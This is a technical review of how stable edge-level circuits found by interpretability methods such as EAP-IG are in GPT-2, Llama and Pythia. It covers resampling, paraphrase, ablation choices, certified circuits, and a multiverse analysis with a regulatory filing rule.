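They began with single edges in GPT-2 small. For each edge, they computed the exact patching score on every prompt pair, then calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. It was often close to 0.5. At that value, an edge that lowers the logit difference by 0.6 on average would typically lower it by 0.3 to 0.9. With EAP's approximate scores, the coefficient was often above 1.

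Exact patching on a fixed pair of prompts returns the same score every time, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the edge really does contribute more to the answer on some prompts than on others. The extra spread in EAP's scores comes from its straight-line approximation.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal from any one edge is too weak for a finite sample to identify stable circuits reliably. But a circuit depends on average scores, whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Even when the standard deviation of an edge's score is as large as its average, the standard error is about 10% of the average with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. Whether that is precise enough depends on how edges are then selected for the circuit.

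### How small score changes produce different circuits

Suppose the analyst keeps the top 200 edges, the cut-off falls at a score of 0.100, and each average score has a standard error of 3%. An edge at 0.200 will be in the circuit every time. Edges at 0.101 and 0.099 will often swap ranks when the prompts change, so a tiny difference in score decides which of them the circuit includes.

The overlap between two runs then depends on how many edges score close to the cut-off. If each run selects 200 edges, with 160 always included and the last 40 drawn from 80 with nearly equal scores, two runs share the 160 and about 20 of the rest. They have about 180 edges in common out of 220 found in at least one run, a Jaccard index of 0.82. If only 100 edges are always included and the other 100 are drawn from 200 with nearly equal scores, the index drops to about 0.60.

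Circuits also have to be connected, which can make them less stable. After selecting edges, the greedy method of Hanna and colleagues removes any that no longer lead anywhere, so if one borderline edge is lost, others that scored well above the cut-off can be removed too.

### Bootstrap samples, new datasets and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues then searched for whole circuits with EAP-IG and changed the prompts in three ways. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of one dataset, generated new datasets from the same broader distribution, and paraphrased all but the subject–verb prompts, which they considered too simple. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

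| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
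| GPT-2 small, subject–verb | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Published mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean of the first five rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The published means cover different sets of tasks because the paraphrase column has no results for the subject–verb agreement task. On the five combinations that all three columns include, the bootstrap mean falls to 0.43.

Two circuits of equal size with an index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a threshold of 0.8 for a stable circuit, which requires two circuits to share about 89% of their edges. An index of 0.561 corresponds to 72%, and 0.43 to 60%.

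Only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement reaches the 0.8 threshold under bootstrap resampling, and with the default settings that circuit has just one edge. The other circuits are also small, with 7 edges for IOI in both Llama models and 16 to 26 in the remaining cases. The threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. If two 7-edge circuits differ in a single edge, they share 6 of 8 distinct edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.75. A 200-edge circuit could have 22 edges replaced and still reach 0.8.

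Circuits overlap much more across new datasets than across bootstrap resamples, which is odd. Two new datasets differ by at least as much sampling noise as two bootstrap resamples of the same size, and any shift in the distribution adds to that difference, so their circuits should overlap equally or less. Méloux and colleagues take the result as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of meaning than under sampling noise, but something else probably differed between the conditions, perhaps the number of prompts.

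The circuit error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full network's. For IOI in the two Llama models, it was 0.66 and 0.69 under the bootstrap, but 0.15 and 0.22 with new datasets. These bootstrap circuits mostly fail to reproduce the behaviour, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. GPT-2 small on IOI is more informative because its bootstrap error is only 0.11. Its index is 0.67, and two runs on the same network still share only about 80% of their edges.

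For GPT-2 small, the indices sometimes formed more than one cluster instead of spreading around a single average. This could mean that the search alternates between a few distinct circuits, or that a few borderline edges enter and leave the circuit together. Méloux and colleagues say their data can't show which explanation is right.

### A scoring rule that reduces the noise

If part of the instability comes from approximate scores, a better approximation should reduce it. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose CEAP (conductance-based EAP), a small change to EAP-IG.

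Let $a^k$ be one entry of an edge's activation after $k$ of the $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and $\partial M^k/\partial a$ the slope of the output metric at that point. The EAP-IG score is then

$$I_{\text{IG}} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M^k}{\partial a}$$

Every slope gets the same weight, even if the activation barely moves in one step and jumps in the next. CEAP weights each slope by the change that happens in its own step:

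$$I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M^k}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation. Suppose the output is a sum of separate branches, and patching a branch freezes it at its corrupted value. A score preserves order if branches that change the output more when patched always get larger absolute scores. Conductance preserves order because summing slope times movement along a branch gives exactly that branch's contribution to the change in output.

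Integrated gradients can get the order wrong, as their counterexample shows. As the input moves from 0 to 3, the first branch's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The output responds to it with a slope of 1 in the first and last steps and ignores it in the middle one, so the branch changes the output by 2/3. The second branch's activation rises evenly by 3, with a constant slope of 1/3, and changes the output by 1. Integrated gradients multiplies the first branch's total movement of 5/3 by its average slope of 2/3, which gives 1.11. The second branch gets $3 \times 1/3 = 1$. The less important branch therefore ranks first. (The published proof prints both scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.)

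This theorem is about ranking edges correctly for one pair of prompts. It doesn't imply that the rankings from two samples will agree, and in a real network later layers mix the branches in ways that a simple sum leaves out. The evidence for better stability therefore comes from the experiments.

Wu and colleagues drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, without replacement, from about 10,000 prompts for each of the same three tasks. They searched for circuits in each template separately, in two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, and computed the Jaccard index between the circuits from each of the six pairs of subsamples. Circuits from CEAP overlapped about as much as circuits from EAP-IG, or more. They plot this gain against circuit size but give no overall average, so it's hard to say how much of the instability CEAP removes. CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness. They attribute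 this to the faithfulness test, which ablates the excluded edges and so moves the activations off the path used to compute the scores.

### Templates with different circuits

A better score can't help if different prompts really rely on different edges. To test this, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, spread over its templates, and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement split into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between them. They report template-dependent circuits for all three tasks, and in Pythia-160M as well.

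Two of their prompts were "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits for these prompts had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they shared about 164 edges. Random sets of those sizes would share about 17. The full network preferred the correct verb form for the second prompt by a margin of 0.12 in probability. When the researchers ran that prompt through the first prompt's circuit, the margin became −0.22, a preference for the wrong form.

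These prompts differ in grammar as well as wording. In the first, the missing verb agrees with "senators", and the earlier verb "like" already shows that a plural is needed. In the second, the verb belongs to a clause about the teachers and agrees with "parent", the nearest noun. A network could reasonably use different parts for the two prompts. Such a difference would be more surprising for IOI, where the templates mostly change the setting or the order of the names.

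Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Each circuit would then be valid for its whole task by definition, but an analyst would still need a threshold for calling two circuits the same.

How much circuits depend on the prompt template varies a lot. Wu and colleagues also studied small networks trained on code, including some with most weights forced to zero, which was intended to make their circuits simpler. The task was to close a quotation with the right kind of mark. Circuits for prompts from different templates had an average overlap index of 0.37 in a normal network and 0.31 in a sparse one with similar test loss, so sparse training didn't merge the templates' circuits. But both values are far above the near-zero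 overlap for subject–verb agreement, and above the 0.03 expected by chance at this circuit size.

### Why rewording looks mild in one study and drastic in the other

Rewording prompts therefore appears to change circuits little in one study, with a mean index of 0.80, and drastically in the other. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the variance study as evidence that paraphrase can produce dramatically different circuits, but in the published version paraphrase has the highest mean overlap.

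| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with reworded prompts | IOI, Greater-Than | Subject–verb, IOI, Greater-Than |
| Prompts behind each circuit in the rewording test | A whole dataset, with scores averaged | One prompt |
| Resampling | 100 bootstrap resamples, with replacement | Four subsamples of 1,000, without replacement |
| Search within resamples | Templates pooled | One template at a time |
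| Typical circuit size | 1 to 26 edges | Hundreds to thousands of edges |

The sampling scheme explains little, because averages vary by nearly the same amount whether prompts are drawn with or without replacement. A bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, while a subsample drawn without replacement has no repeats. Drawing 1,000 prompts from 10,000 without replacement, rather than with it, lowers the variance of an average by only 10%.

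The choice of tasks matters more. The starkest separation of templates comes from subject–verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase at all.

Pooling probably matters most, because pooled runs can agree closely even when the circuits for separate templates share no edges. Suppose a network uses one set of 100 edges for template A and 100 entirely different edges for template B. A search on prompts from both templates averages the scores and returns all 200 edges if they stay above the cut-off. Another dataset with the same mix returns the same 200, for a Jaccard index of 1. Searching each template separately would give two circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.

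Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced such a union in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges. One task was addition, and the other was entity binding, in which the prompt places different objects in lettered boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. The table shows the normalised faithfulness of each circuit on each task.

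| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is as faithful as the separate circuits, so an analyst who saw only the mixed circuit would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

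A decisive comparison would paraphrase one template at a time and also repeat the circuit search on new prompts from the original template. Without that repeat, comparing single-prompt circuits somewhat overstates the effect of wording, because differences between individual prompts aren't averaged out. This overstatement can't explain the near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small, where prompts within the same group of templates did have similar circuits.

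### Whole components instead of edges

CircuitKIT, a toolkit for circuit discovery, has reported higher stability, with Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92 for circuits made of nodes. Those values would meet or exceed the proposed threshold, but nodes are coarser units than edges, and that alone can raise the index.

Suppose two circuits have the same number of nodes, and each contains every edge between its own nodes. They then share an edge only if they share both of its nodes. A node-level index of 0.80 means that the circuits share 89% of their nodes and therefore about 79% of their edges, which gives an edge-level index of 0.65. Similarly, a node-level index of 0.92 corresponds to an edge-level index of 0.85. The edge-level bootstrap result for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.67, falls within that range. Much of the apparent difference between the studies could therefore come from measuring overlap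 in nodes in some cases and edges in others.

The gap can be much larger. Any two of Mahale's random 1,000-edge circuits would have a node-level index of 1 despite sharing almost no edges, because each circuit touches every head and MLP block.

Node-level agreement is still the right test for claims only about which heads take part in a task, such as copying the remaining name, since those claims don't depend on the edges between heads. But a node-level index of 0.9 doesn't support a claim about how information travels from head to head. Reporting node-level and edge-level indices for the same runs would show how much of the node-level stability extends to the edges.

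### Grouping prompts before the search

If pooling can merge separate mechanisms, an analyst could sort the prompts before searching for circuits. To see how often sorting is needed, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the wording or the order of names, and others changed the difficulty, for example by adding a third person to IOI. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested each circuit on other variants of the same task.

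The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, both circuits transferred, meaning that each was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. The one-way cases are hard to interpret because one variant may need everything the other needs and more, or the two may use different mechanisms that partly overlap.

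Edge overlap differed little between these groups. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. An index of about 0.5 is therefore very weak evidence about whether two circuits can replace each other.

Position had a more regular effect. The researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts that listed eight objects in boxes, and varied which one the prompt asked about. The index was 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions and 0.41 between the circuits for the first and eighth. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

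Their remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), groups the prompts before searching for circuits and leaves the search method unchanged. In the version they tested, DCD lists the edges that together hold 99% of each prompt's total score. It compresses these lists to 20 dimensions, clusters them with k-means, and runs a separate circuit search on each cluster.

The clustering worked well where the differences were large, and it separated different tasks perfectly. In the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, it put 87% to 100% of prompts into clusters dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. However, different clusters produced circuits that covered different variants in only 4 of these 7 pairs, and random splits of the same data did so in 2. In the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

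The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. For mixtures within one task, Rai and colleagues used the known number of variants because their automatic criterion split the data too finely. Someone studying an unfamiliar task wouldn't know that number. The researchers treat the clusters only as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, and these results don't support much more than that.

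### Certified Circuits

Another response to unstable circuits is to keep only the components found in almost every sample. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing search many times on random subsets of a dataset and decide on each component by a vote across the runs. The components are edges in the GPT-2 small experiments and feature channels in the image-model experiments.

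In each run, the procedure deletes each prompt independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and searches for a circuit using the rest. After 1,000 runs, it includes a component if the estimated probability of selecting it is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9, and rejects it if the probability of rejecting it is above $\tau$. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit. It abstains on most edges near the cut-off, which cause much of the instability in a single run.

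The guarantee applies to changes in the dataset of up to $r$ edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one prompt, and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For IOI, with $\tau = 0.90$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$, the guarantee covers 9 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts, however damaging those edits are. It holds because each run deletes most prompts, so one bad prompt affects only a few votes.

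Anani and colleagues state that the decision on every certified component stays the same within this radius, with 99.9% confidence. Their proof shows only that the share of runs selecting a component stays on the same side of one half, not that the majority stays above $\tau$. In their image experiments, with $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the radius is one edit. If 95.1% of runs select a component and someone adds one new image, the 60% of runs that delete the image give the same results as before, but the other 40% could all reject the component. Its support could then fall to 57%, still a majority but far below 95%. The procedure would abstain, and the component would drop out of the circuit. Components on which it first abstained have no guarantee and could enter. The proof therefore rules out a reversal from "in" to "out", but the circuit can still change.

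A typical bootstrap resample of 100 prompts omits about 37 of them and fills their places with repeats, which amounts to about 37 edits. That is more than the radius of 9 for IOI, but the published radii for Greater-Than and a harder version of IOI, 50 and 42, would cover most bootstrap resamples. A completely new dataset would require 100 edits, which is more than any of these radii.

Those larger radii come from deleting 99% of the prompts in each run. With 100 prompts, a run would keep one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none. If an empty run counted as a vote against every edge, no edge could get the 85% or 90% of votes that these settings require. The procedure must therefore treat empty runs differently, and redrawing them would violate the formula's assumption that deletions are independent.

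Voting on such tiny samples also changes what the circuit represents, because it keeps little more than the edges selected on nearly every individual prompt. If two templates used different sets of edges, the edges specific to either template would get too few votes, and only the shared edges would remain. A pooled search makes the opposite error and returns the union of the two sets.

The certified circuits did perform well. In GPT-2 small, they matched the accuracy of the best EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. The IOI circuit still contained 12.9% of all edges, or about 4,200, whereas Hanna and colleagues aim for 1–2%. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on other image collections, certified circuits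 generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did.

Anani and colleagues suggest that the unstable components were often responding to incidental cues, such as the wrist next to a watch. The guarantee doesn't depend on this explanation. It covers only changes to the examples, so a vote with a different ablation or output metric could certify a different set of edges.

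## Circuits found with different ablations, metrics and thresholds

More prompts can reduce sampling noise, but an analyst must still choose which value replaces an ablated activation and how many edges to keep. Miller and colleagues raised this issue in 2024. They kept the edges of circuits that other researchers had published and changed only how they measured faithfulness.

Their scheme defines an ablation by six choices, and even those that look interchangeable can matter. To test a circuit, an analyst can run a clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components to their clean values. A perfect circuit passes both tests. In the second test, however, the clean signal can travel from the restored components along edges that the circuit leaves out, so an incomplete circuit may also pass.

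### Retesting the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit on clean prompts by replacing each head outside the circuit with its mean activation over prompts with three unrelated names. They took into account the token positions at which each head was supposed to act. The circuit recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with variations.

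| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from one other prompt instead of the mean | Lower (statistically clear for heads, not for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that repeat the second name, or only those that repeat the first | Differs systematically between the two |
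| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the correct name by a larger margin than the full network's does, so the edges left out of the circuit must, on balance, reduce that margin. This is a problem for the original claim because this version of the test best matches how Wang and colleagues described their circuit, in terms of edges and positions.

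Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average because it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

### Which disagreements are errors

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit must perform. Their best evidence comes from a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the position of each token.

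The edge carries positional information, which is the same in every prompt. If the analyst replaces the edge's value with its value on another prompt, the output doesn't change, so under this test the edge isn't part of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero destroys the positional information, so under that test it is. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit when they tested three search methods that replace values with those from other prompts, and all three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the correct circuit and made all three methods score edges directly, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

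Both circuits are valid, but for different definitions of the task. The analyst has to decide whether the task includes working out the position. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for IOI. Zero ablation would include the components that make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation leaves those out and isolates the components that choose between the two names.

This explanation doesn't cover everything in the table. Wang and colleagues computed their means from about seven examples per template, and if a score changes when the analyst adds examples, part of it is estimation error. Averaging percentages is a poor choice because the percentage becomes very large on any prompt where the full network barely prefers either name. Ablating whole heads is the wrong way to test a claim about edges. In each of these cases, one option is better than the other, so the two shouldn't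 be treated as different tasks.

The difference between mean values and values from another prompt is harder to classify. Both ablations remove information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant, so they should test roughly the same thing, but their results can differ. In another of Miller and colleagues' tests, the network has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, it gets about 33% right, the same as guessing. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it gets 0% right, because this ablation replaces information about the right sport with information about a wrong one.

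### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of ablating a component, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which either makes the network process the prompt as if it were a different one or produces a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A component's importance should depend only on deletion, but an ordinary ablation measures both effects together.

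Their remedy is to choose the replacement value that does the least damage. For a component $A$, the network $M$ and a task distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the value is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a), M(X))$$

where $M_A(X,a)$ is the network's output on prompt $X$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance from the network's normal output. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

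Zero, the mean, a value from a randomly drawn prompt and the constant $a^*$ all carry no information about the current prompt, so all four ablations delete the same amount of information. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from each possible constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.

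On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation for the median head or MLP block, 18% as much as substituting a value from a random task prompt, and 11% as much as zero ablation. The choice of ablation also changed how small a good circuit could be. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation was 62% closer to the full network in KL divergence than the best circuit under mean ablation, and 32% closer than the best circuit under patching from a matched corrupted prompt.

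Li and Janson also found that handmade circuits look nearly optimal only under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size as the handmade IOI circuit had 29% lower loss under this method, but under the other ablations even smaller circuits had 84–85% lower loss than the handmade one. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, reasoning that a careful manual analysis probably found the important parts. This argument is weaker than the proof, since Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit failed their hardest test.

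Optimal ablation settles which prompt-independent replacement value to use if the analyst wants to measure the loss of prompt-specific information. It doesn't settle whether that loss is the right thing to measure. A constant fitted to the task can supply whatever the task requires on every prompt, so the circuit can omit the components that make the model output a name, as happens with mean ablation. The fitted constants may also help the circuit by holding excluded components at values they never take in normal use. Lower losses don't show that repeated searches would find similar circuits, and Li and Janson don't report the overlap between circuits from separate runs.

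### Searching again with other settings

In trained networks, Miller and colleagues changed only how they tested circuits, so their suggestion that another ablation would have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit remained a conjecture. Méloux and colleagues reran the search with seven configurations that varied the score estimator, how scores were aggregated over prompts, and the replacement value. They compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven, which in every case was identical to at least one of them. The table gives the Jaccard index, with the number of edges in brackets.

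| Estimator, aggregation, replacement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | GPT-2 small, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted prompt | 0.417 (23) | 0.286 (3) | 0.391 (12) |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted prompt | 0.098 (17) | 0.125 (12) | 0.042 (5) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, corrupted prompt | 0.086 (10) | 1.000 (6) | 1.000 (20) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean | 1.000 (28) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (20) |
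| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean per position | 0.298 (33) | 1.000 (6) | 0.783 (21) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, corrupted prompt | 0.571 (16) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (20) |
| Slopes at the clean and corrupted prompts only, sum, corrupted prompt | 0.419 (16) | 0.071 (9) | 0.696 (19) |

The lowest index values that Méloux and colleagues highlight for Llama, 0.071 and 0.086, are for pairs of very small circuits. The circuits with an index of 0.071 have 9 and 6 edges and share one, while those with an index of 0.086 have 10 and 28 edges and share three.

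They attribute the 0.086 to two simultaneous changes, from summing to taking the median and from mean values to corrupted-prompt values. The circuit sizes in the table let us separate the two effects. The 16-edge circuit in the same column differs from the 28-edge median circuit only in its replacement value, and their index of 0.571 is 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies inside the larger. The 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, so it shares at most three with the 16-edge one. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from switching to the median, which ignores edges that matter a lot on a minority of prompts.

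Containment also explains a very low index in the paper's additional results. For IOI in the original Llama-3.2-1B, one estimator returned a circuit of 448 edges, while the median circuit had 7. The index between the two circuits is 0.016, which is 7/448, so the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one.

The results for GPT-2 small on IOI are more encouraging. Three configurations returned the same 20 edges, although they used different replacement values and aggregation methods. Most of the changes that did affect which edges were returned were changes of estimator. Exact patching could in principle resolve these disagreements by showing which estimator ranked the edges correctly.

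It is unclear whether the Llama circuits explain much. On IOI, all five circuits that used corrupted-prompt values disagree with the full network on 69% of prompts and have the same KL divergence to two digits, whether they contain 3 edges or 12. The five circuits on Greater-Than also all have the same error, 20%. The circuits may be interchangeable, or so few edges may hardly affect the output, in which case the score reflects the ablated background.

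Méloux and colleagues also varied all the settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges (about 1.4%) appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. They write in their summary that 7 edges appeared in over 80%, but their ranked list shows 4. The most frequent edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%, so no edge was found under every combination of settings.

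### Varying the size of the corruption

Some settings vary continuously. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. Both circuit error and the overlap between circuits changed with the amplitude. The overlap varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2.

They treat changing the amplitude as changing the question being asked. But they plot the overlap at each amplitude, so the peak at 0.2 shows where repeated searches are least consistent. A direct test would compare circuits found at 0.05 with circuits found at 1. If circuits agreed within each amplitude but differed between amplitudes, the question would have changed. If they disagreed as much within each amplitude as between amplitudes, noise would be the simpler explanation.

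Sweeping the amplitude, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, is still useful. Finding the same edges across a hundredfold range supports a broader claim than finding them at a single value.

### A multiverse of analyses

Testing a few configurations can show that settings matter, but not how often two reasonable analysts would disagree. To measure this, Mahale used a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, runs all the combinations and reports the whole distribution of results. Psychologists developed the method because undisclosed choices in data analysis can make almost any result look significant.

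The August 2026 study applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small. Its grid crossed seven objectives for scoring edges, seven ablation types, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt wordings and five seeds for sampling prompts. All the options came from published implementations. Two ablation types don't use corrupted prompts, so they weren't crossed with the four kinds, and the full grid had 18,480 specifications. One scoring objective crashed on every attempt because of a software library error, which left 15,840.

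Mahale pre-registered the study, committing to the analysis plan before running the main experiment, and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. This guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the results, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen options are sensible.

Only 7,561 specifications produced a circuit that met the threshold. The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.14 and the median was 0.04, with 1% of pairs scoring above 0.8.

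Differences in circuit size account for much of the near-total disagreement that the median suggests. Different settings selected circuits ranging from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the index can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. By the published counts, 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, so they could not have scored above 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. The median therefore provides little evidence about whether different settings rank the same edges highly.

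### From circuits to claims

Readers of an interpretability report usually care more about the conclusion than about edge lists, so Mahale also compared the standardised regulatory statements about size and layers derived from the circuits. Fixed code generated these statements because a language model would have added its own variation.

If $N$ specifications produce circuits and $n_c$ of them lead to statement $c$, the flip rate, or the chance that two of them lead to different statements, is

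$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study the network, and six report early layers and four report late layers. Of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 30 agree on early layers and 12 on late layers, so $F = 1 - 42/90 = 0.53$.

The specifications in the study led to nine different statements, and the flip rate was 73.2%. It would have been about 88.9% if all nine statements had been equally common. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, described a distributed mechanism in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, described a sparse mechanism in late layers.

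Mahale considers the two statements contradictory, and a regulator who received both would be right to worry. The contradiction is less stark once circuit size is taken into account. Within each size, the 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same statement, and the published counts imply that it was the early-layer one. These circuits account for 87% of the cases in which that statement occurred. A search that keeps 15–31% of a network's edges includes a lot of general machinery, while a search that keeps ten edges mostly finds the last steps before the output. Both statements could be accurate for the edges they cover, but neither filing would mention how many edges the search kept.

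Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1%. Even this figure understates how often circuits of ordinary size lead to conflicting statements, because the average includes very large circuits, whose statements never conflict with one another. The full nine-way statement has a nearly identical average of 27.5%, but the published counts give a flip rate of about 45% when circuits of 5,000 edges or more are left out. At 500 edges, close to the size Hanna and colleagues aim for, it is 43%.

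### Which choices matter most

To see which decisions drive the statements, Mahale held one at a time fixed and computed the flip rate among specifications that shared it.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation type | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring edges | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
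| Seed (which prompts are sampled) | 73.1% |

The choice of evaluation metric affects the results most, and sampling new prompts makes almost no difference by comparison. But no single rule, such as "always use mean ablation", would bring analysts close to agreement.

The structure of the circuits depends on different factors. In a separate analysis, the combination of ablation type and corrupted prompt explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric explained 0.7%. Mahale concludes that a standards body looking only at structure would standardise the ablation, and almost all the conflicting statements would remain.

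That inference goes a little too far. The 78.8% belongs to an interaction, in which the effect of an ablation depends on the corrupted prompts used with it. The table fixes either the ablation or the corrupted prompts, never both, so it can't show what standardizing both would achieve. "Structure" here also means only the number of edges, so if two settings produced circuits of the same size with no edges in common, this analysis would count them as identical.

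### When is a claim stable enough to file?

Mahale proposes a rule for regulators. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of specifications that lead to the most common statement. The claim is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The most common statement had the support of 41.1% of specifications, below the 95%, 90% and 80% needed at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Coarser statements also failed. The most lenient version, which had two possible answers, reached 72.9%.

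The rule is practical because a regulator can apply it without deciding which ablation or metric is correct. The company lists the settings it considers defensible, publishes the code that turns circuits into statements, and reports how many of those settings lead to the same statement.

Even at the 20% tolerance, where 80% of specifications agree, two chosen at random will conflict 32–36% of the time, depending on how much the other 20% agree with each other. The share that agree also depends on which settings go into the grid. A company could raise that share by listing several near-copies of a setting that gives the desired answer, or could make the possible statements vaguer so that there are fewer of them. A regulator would therefore still have to review the list of settings.

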